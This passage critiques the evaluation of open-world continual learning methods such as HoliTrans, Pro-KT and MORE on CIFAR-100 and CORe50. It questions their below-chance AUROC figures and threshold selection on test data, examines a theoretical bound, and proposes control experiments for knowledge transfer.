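The CIRO test used CIFAR-100, with 90 classes split across nine tasks and another ten that the model never learned. Classes from later tasks also counted as unknown until the model learned them. The KIRO test used CORe50, a collection of object images recorded under varying conditions. Its 25 known classes returned under new conditions in four tasks, while another 25 classes stayed unknown. Because the known classes kept returning, the KIRO test provides little evidence about forgetting in class-incremental learning.

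Li and colleagues averaged the results over three task orders. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown samples that a method accepts. Unlike FPR@95, it doesn't fix the share of known samples accepted.

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | AUROC | FPR | CORe50: accuracy | AUROC | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC with largest logit | 0.468 | 0.092 | 0.878 | 0.472 | 0.212 | 0.963 |
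| MORE | 0.716 | 0.717 | 0.492 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.517 |
| Pro-KT | 0.779 | 0.745 | 0.397 | 0.635 | 0.675 | 0.451 |
| HoliTrans, evenly spaced search | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.202 | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.055 |
| HoliTrans | 0.851 | 0.858 | 0.193 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.097 |

HoliTrans outperformed MORE and Pro-KT on every measure. However, Pro-KT's AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.745 in this comparison and 0.910 in its own paper, which used different unknown classes. HoliTrans's FPR on CORe50 is 0.097 in the main results but 0.054 in the ablation study.

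The version without artificial samples has the same average scores as RanPAC with the largest logit. Adding artificial samples appears to raise accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 38 points and AUROC by 77, but whether the samples caused these gains depends on what the two measures include.

### What the accuracy and AUROC figures count

RanPAC's accuracy of 0.468 on CIFAR-100 is about half the 92.2% that its developers reported, probably because accuracy here includes unknown samples, which count as correct only if the system rejects them. Li and colleagues say they assess classification and rejection together instead of with separate measures. Averaged over the nine stages, half of the test classes are unknown, so a classifier that got 93% of known samples right and never rejected anything would score about 0.47. The same is true on CORe50, where half of the test samples are unknown.

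The baselines' AUROCs are harder to explain. On both datasets, all 20 combinations of an ordinary learner with a detector have AUROCs between 0.089 and 0.411, below the 0.5 expected by chance. An AUROC of 0.092 means that in about 91% of pairs of one known and one unknown sample, the detector ranks the unknown one as more familiar. Reversing that ranking would give 0.908. With their scores reversed, 16 of the 20 combinations would beat HoliTrans's 0.858 on CIFAR-100, and eight would beat its 0.748 on CORe50.

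The values below 0.5 could come from a reversed convention in a step of the evaluation that all the detectors share, such as the choice of which group counts as known. A missing minus sign in one kind of score can't be the whole cause, because the entropy and logit detectors both fall below 0.5, even though high entropy indicates an unknown sample and a high logit indicates a known one. The paper doesn't give enough detail to establish the cause, but running its code on a few samples whose scores are already known would identify it.

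HoliTrans's own AUROC seems to be a different measure. Replacing the ternary search with an evenly spaced one changes only the threshold, so it can't affect a ranking. Yet AUROC on CORe50 fell from 0.748 to 0.609. It would depend on the threshold if the evaluation used the final accept-or-reject decisions as scores, in which case

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12\,(\text{share of known accepted} + \text{share of unknown rejected})$$

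This would also explain why accuracy and AUROC coincide on CORe50. The test has nearly equal numbers of known and unknown samples (7,528 and 7,466), so the formula gives almost the same result as the share of correct decisions. Accuracy and AUROC would then match if the system also put nearly every accepted known sample in the right class.

If so, the CORe50 figures imply a severe tradeoff. HoliTrans rejects 90.3% of unknown samples, so its overall accuracy of 0.748 means it classifies only about 59% of known samples correctly. The same calculation gives about 90% for RanPAC, which rejects almost nothing. HoliTrans's higher overall accuracy would then come from rejecting far more samples, both known and unknown.

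The two AUROC problems may have a common explanation. HoliTrans's familiarity score is the highest output of a RanPAC-style classifier. The largest-logit baseline uses the same score, so both should rank the samples in the same order. A reversed value of 0.908 for that ranking is consistent with HoliTrans's 0.858, because converting scores to yes-or-no decisions usually lowers AUROC. The artificial samples may therefore have supplied a useful threshold without making known and unknown samples easier to separate.

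### Choosing the threshold on test samples

According to the published algorithm, HoliTrans combines the artificial samples with the test set and searches for $r$ on the combined set. The search requires labels that mark each sample as known or unknown. If it uses these labels for real test samples, the reported accuracy is measured partly on data used to choose the threshold.

Fitting a single threshold to thousands of samples causes little overfitting in the usual sense. The method's advantage is that it uses the scores of the real unknown samples to set the threshold, which ordinary detectors don't have. It could also reset the threshold after each task, which would compensate for any general drift in scores.

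The paper is inconsistent on this point. In another passage, the search set consists of artificial samples, and one plot compares the best $r$ for the real data with the $r$ that HoliTrans finds. That comparison would make little sense if the search already used the real data. Choosing $r$ from artificial samples alone, or from a validation set with other unknown classes, would remove the doubt.

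The evenly spaced search looks for the same threshold as the ternary search, so a fine enough grid should find nearly the same value. The 14-point loss on CORe50 suggests that the grid was coarse or that the best range of thresholds is very narrow. A narrow range would make HoliTrans fragile in use, where nobody can check the threshold against labelled unknown samples.

### Can open risk and classification error be separated?

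Li and colleagues argue that open risk and classification error influence each other so strongly that no method can treat them separately. Their main evidence is plots of the class scores of four methods in the four scenarios. The methods assigned unknown samples to known classes, and the scores for different classes were closer together in the harder scenarios.

None of the four methods has a rule for rejecting samples, so each had to assign every unknown sample to a known class. Their mistakes don't show that one kind of error causes the other, because the harder scenarios may make both more common. CINO and CIRO differ only in whether unknown samples return at test time. An ordinary classifier doesn't learn from test samples, so the return of unknown samples can't change how it scores a given image.

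The theory doesn't establish the link either. Theorem 3 bounds the classification error on all tasks by combining three estimates for each old task. Leaving out a term for limited sample size, the bound for old task $i$ is

$$\gamma\,\hat\varepsilon_i(h_t) + \alpha\bigl[\hat\varepsilon_i(h_t, h_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_i(h_{t-1})\bigr] + \beta\bigl[\hat\varepsilon_t(h_t, h_{t-1}) + \tfrac12 d(D_i, D_t) + \varepsilon_i(h_{t-1})\bigr]$$

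with $\gamma + \alpha + \beta = 1$. The first estimate is the new model's error on replayed samples. The second adds the old model's error to the share of replayed samples on which the two models disagree. The third measures disagreement on the new task's samples instead, and adds a penalty $d$ for how much the two tasks' data differ.

Suppose the new model gets 10% of replayed cats and dogs wrong and disagrees with the old model on 4%, and the old model's error was 5%. With equal weight on the first two estimates, the bound is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.04 + 0.05) = 0.095. The third estimate is of little use when tasks have clearly different classes, because half of $d$ then approaches 1, the highest possible error rate.

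No term in the bound involves unknown samples. A separate theorem defines open risk as the average loss on these samples, but the paper never combines the two results. Theorem 3 would therefore hold even if open risk had no effect on classification.

Li and colleagues present their claim as a correction to earlier work, including papers by Kim and colleagues, which they say treated the two problems as "orthogonal". That description is hard to reconcile with the theorems of Kim and colleagues, which link the two. The bound in those theorems does hold for separately trained predictors, but Kim and colleagues add that joint training creates a "functional relationship" between the within-task and task-id losses, which depends on the implementation.

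Their result doesn't prove Li and colleagues' claim either, because it links accuracy only to detection among the learned tasks. A model's ability to reject foreign unknowns can still vary while its accuracy on known classes stays the same.

The weaker claim that the two errors affect each other is much easier to defend. Any threshold trades wrongly accepted unknown samples against wrongly rejected known ones, and training that changes shared features can affect both errors. HoliTrans's results show a tradeoff of this kind on CIFAR-100, where reducing the number of random features from 2,500 to 400 lowered FPR from 0.124 to 0.059 but also lowered accuracy from 0.863 to 0.833.

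Yet HoliTrans handles the two jobs separately. It computes the classifier from labelled images, and the threshold determines only whether the classifier's answer is used. The paper criticises earlier methods for this kind of combination. Li's thesis nevertheless includes the proposition that open-world continual learning is "a distinct and unified paradigm". These experiments don't show that the problem needs a unified method, though the term may be a useful name for a practical problem.

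### Control runs for each direction

None of the three papers includes a run that isolates transfer in either direction. For each method, the table lists the closest published comparison and one that would isolate transfer better.

| Method | Published comparison | What else changes | Cleaner control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-KT | with and without the prompt bank | the whole transformer trains | keep the transformer frozen and hide only the prompts from other tasks |
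| OFCL | with and without the knowledge space | a softmax layer replaces the spheres | keep the known classes' spheres and remove only the clusters of unknown samples |
| HoliTrans | with and without artificial samples | the rule for rejecting samples | keep the rule and change which known classes enter the running sums |

Measuring known-to-unknown transfer in HoliTrans would take little compute, because its features stay frozen after the first task. One run could add cows and horses to the sums, and a control run could add the same number of extra cat and dog photographs instead. Both runs would score the same test photographs of cats and dogs and the same foreign unknowns. The difference in AUROC, computed from the raw scores, would be the transfer from cows and horses.

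In the other direction, HoliTrans can't improve the choice between known classes. The artificial unknowns never enter $G$ or $C$, so a photograph classified as a cow can only keep that label or be relabelled "unknown". A modified version could add the artificial unknowns to $G$ as examples of no class, so that they count as evidence against every class in that region of feature space. A control version would instead add the same number of random vectors of the same length. Comparing the two versions' accuracy before any rejection would show whether the artificial unknowns helped.

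OFCL is the only one of the three methods that stores real unknown samples in a reusable form. An experiment could test whether this helps by comparing two runs that learn cats and dogs in task 1, then reject the same foxes, and then learn foxes from the same five labelled images in task 2. One run would keep its cluster of rejected foxes and the other would delete it. Comparing accuracy on foxes would show whether the cluster helped with the new class, and comparing accuracy on cats and dogs would show whether it protected or harmed the old ones.

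Li also applied the approach to fraud detection across financial regions, where the system has to adapt to new kinds of fraud without forgetting earlier ones. The same experiment would suit this application, since investigators can later determine what a rejected transaction was. One system would keep the rejected transactions until their labels arrived, and the other would learn only from the labelled cases.
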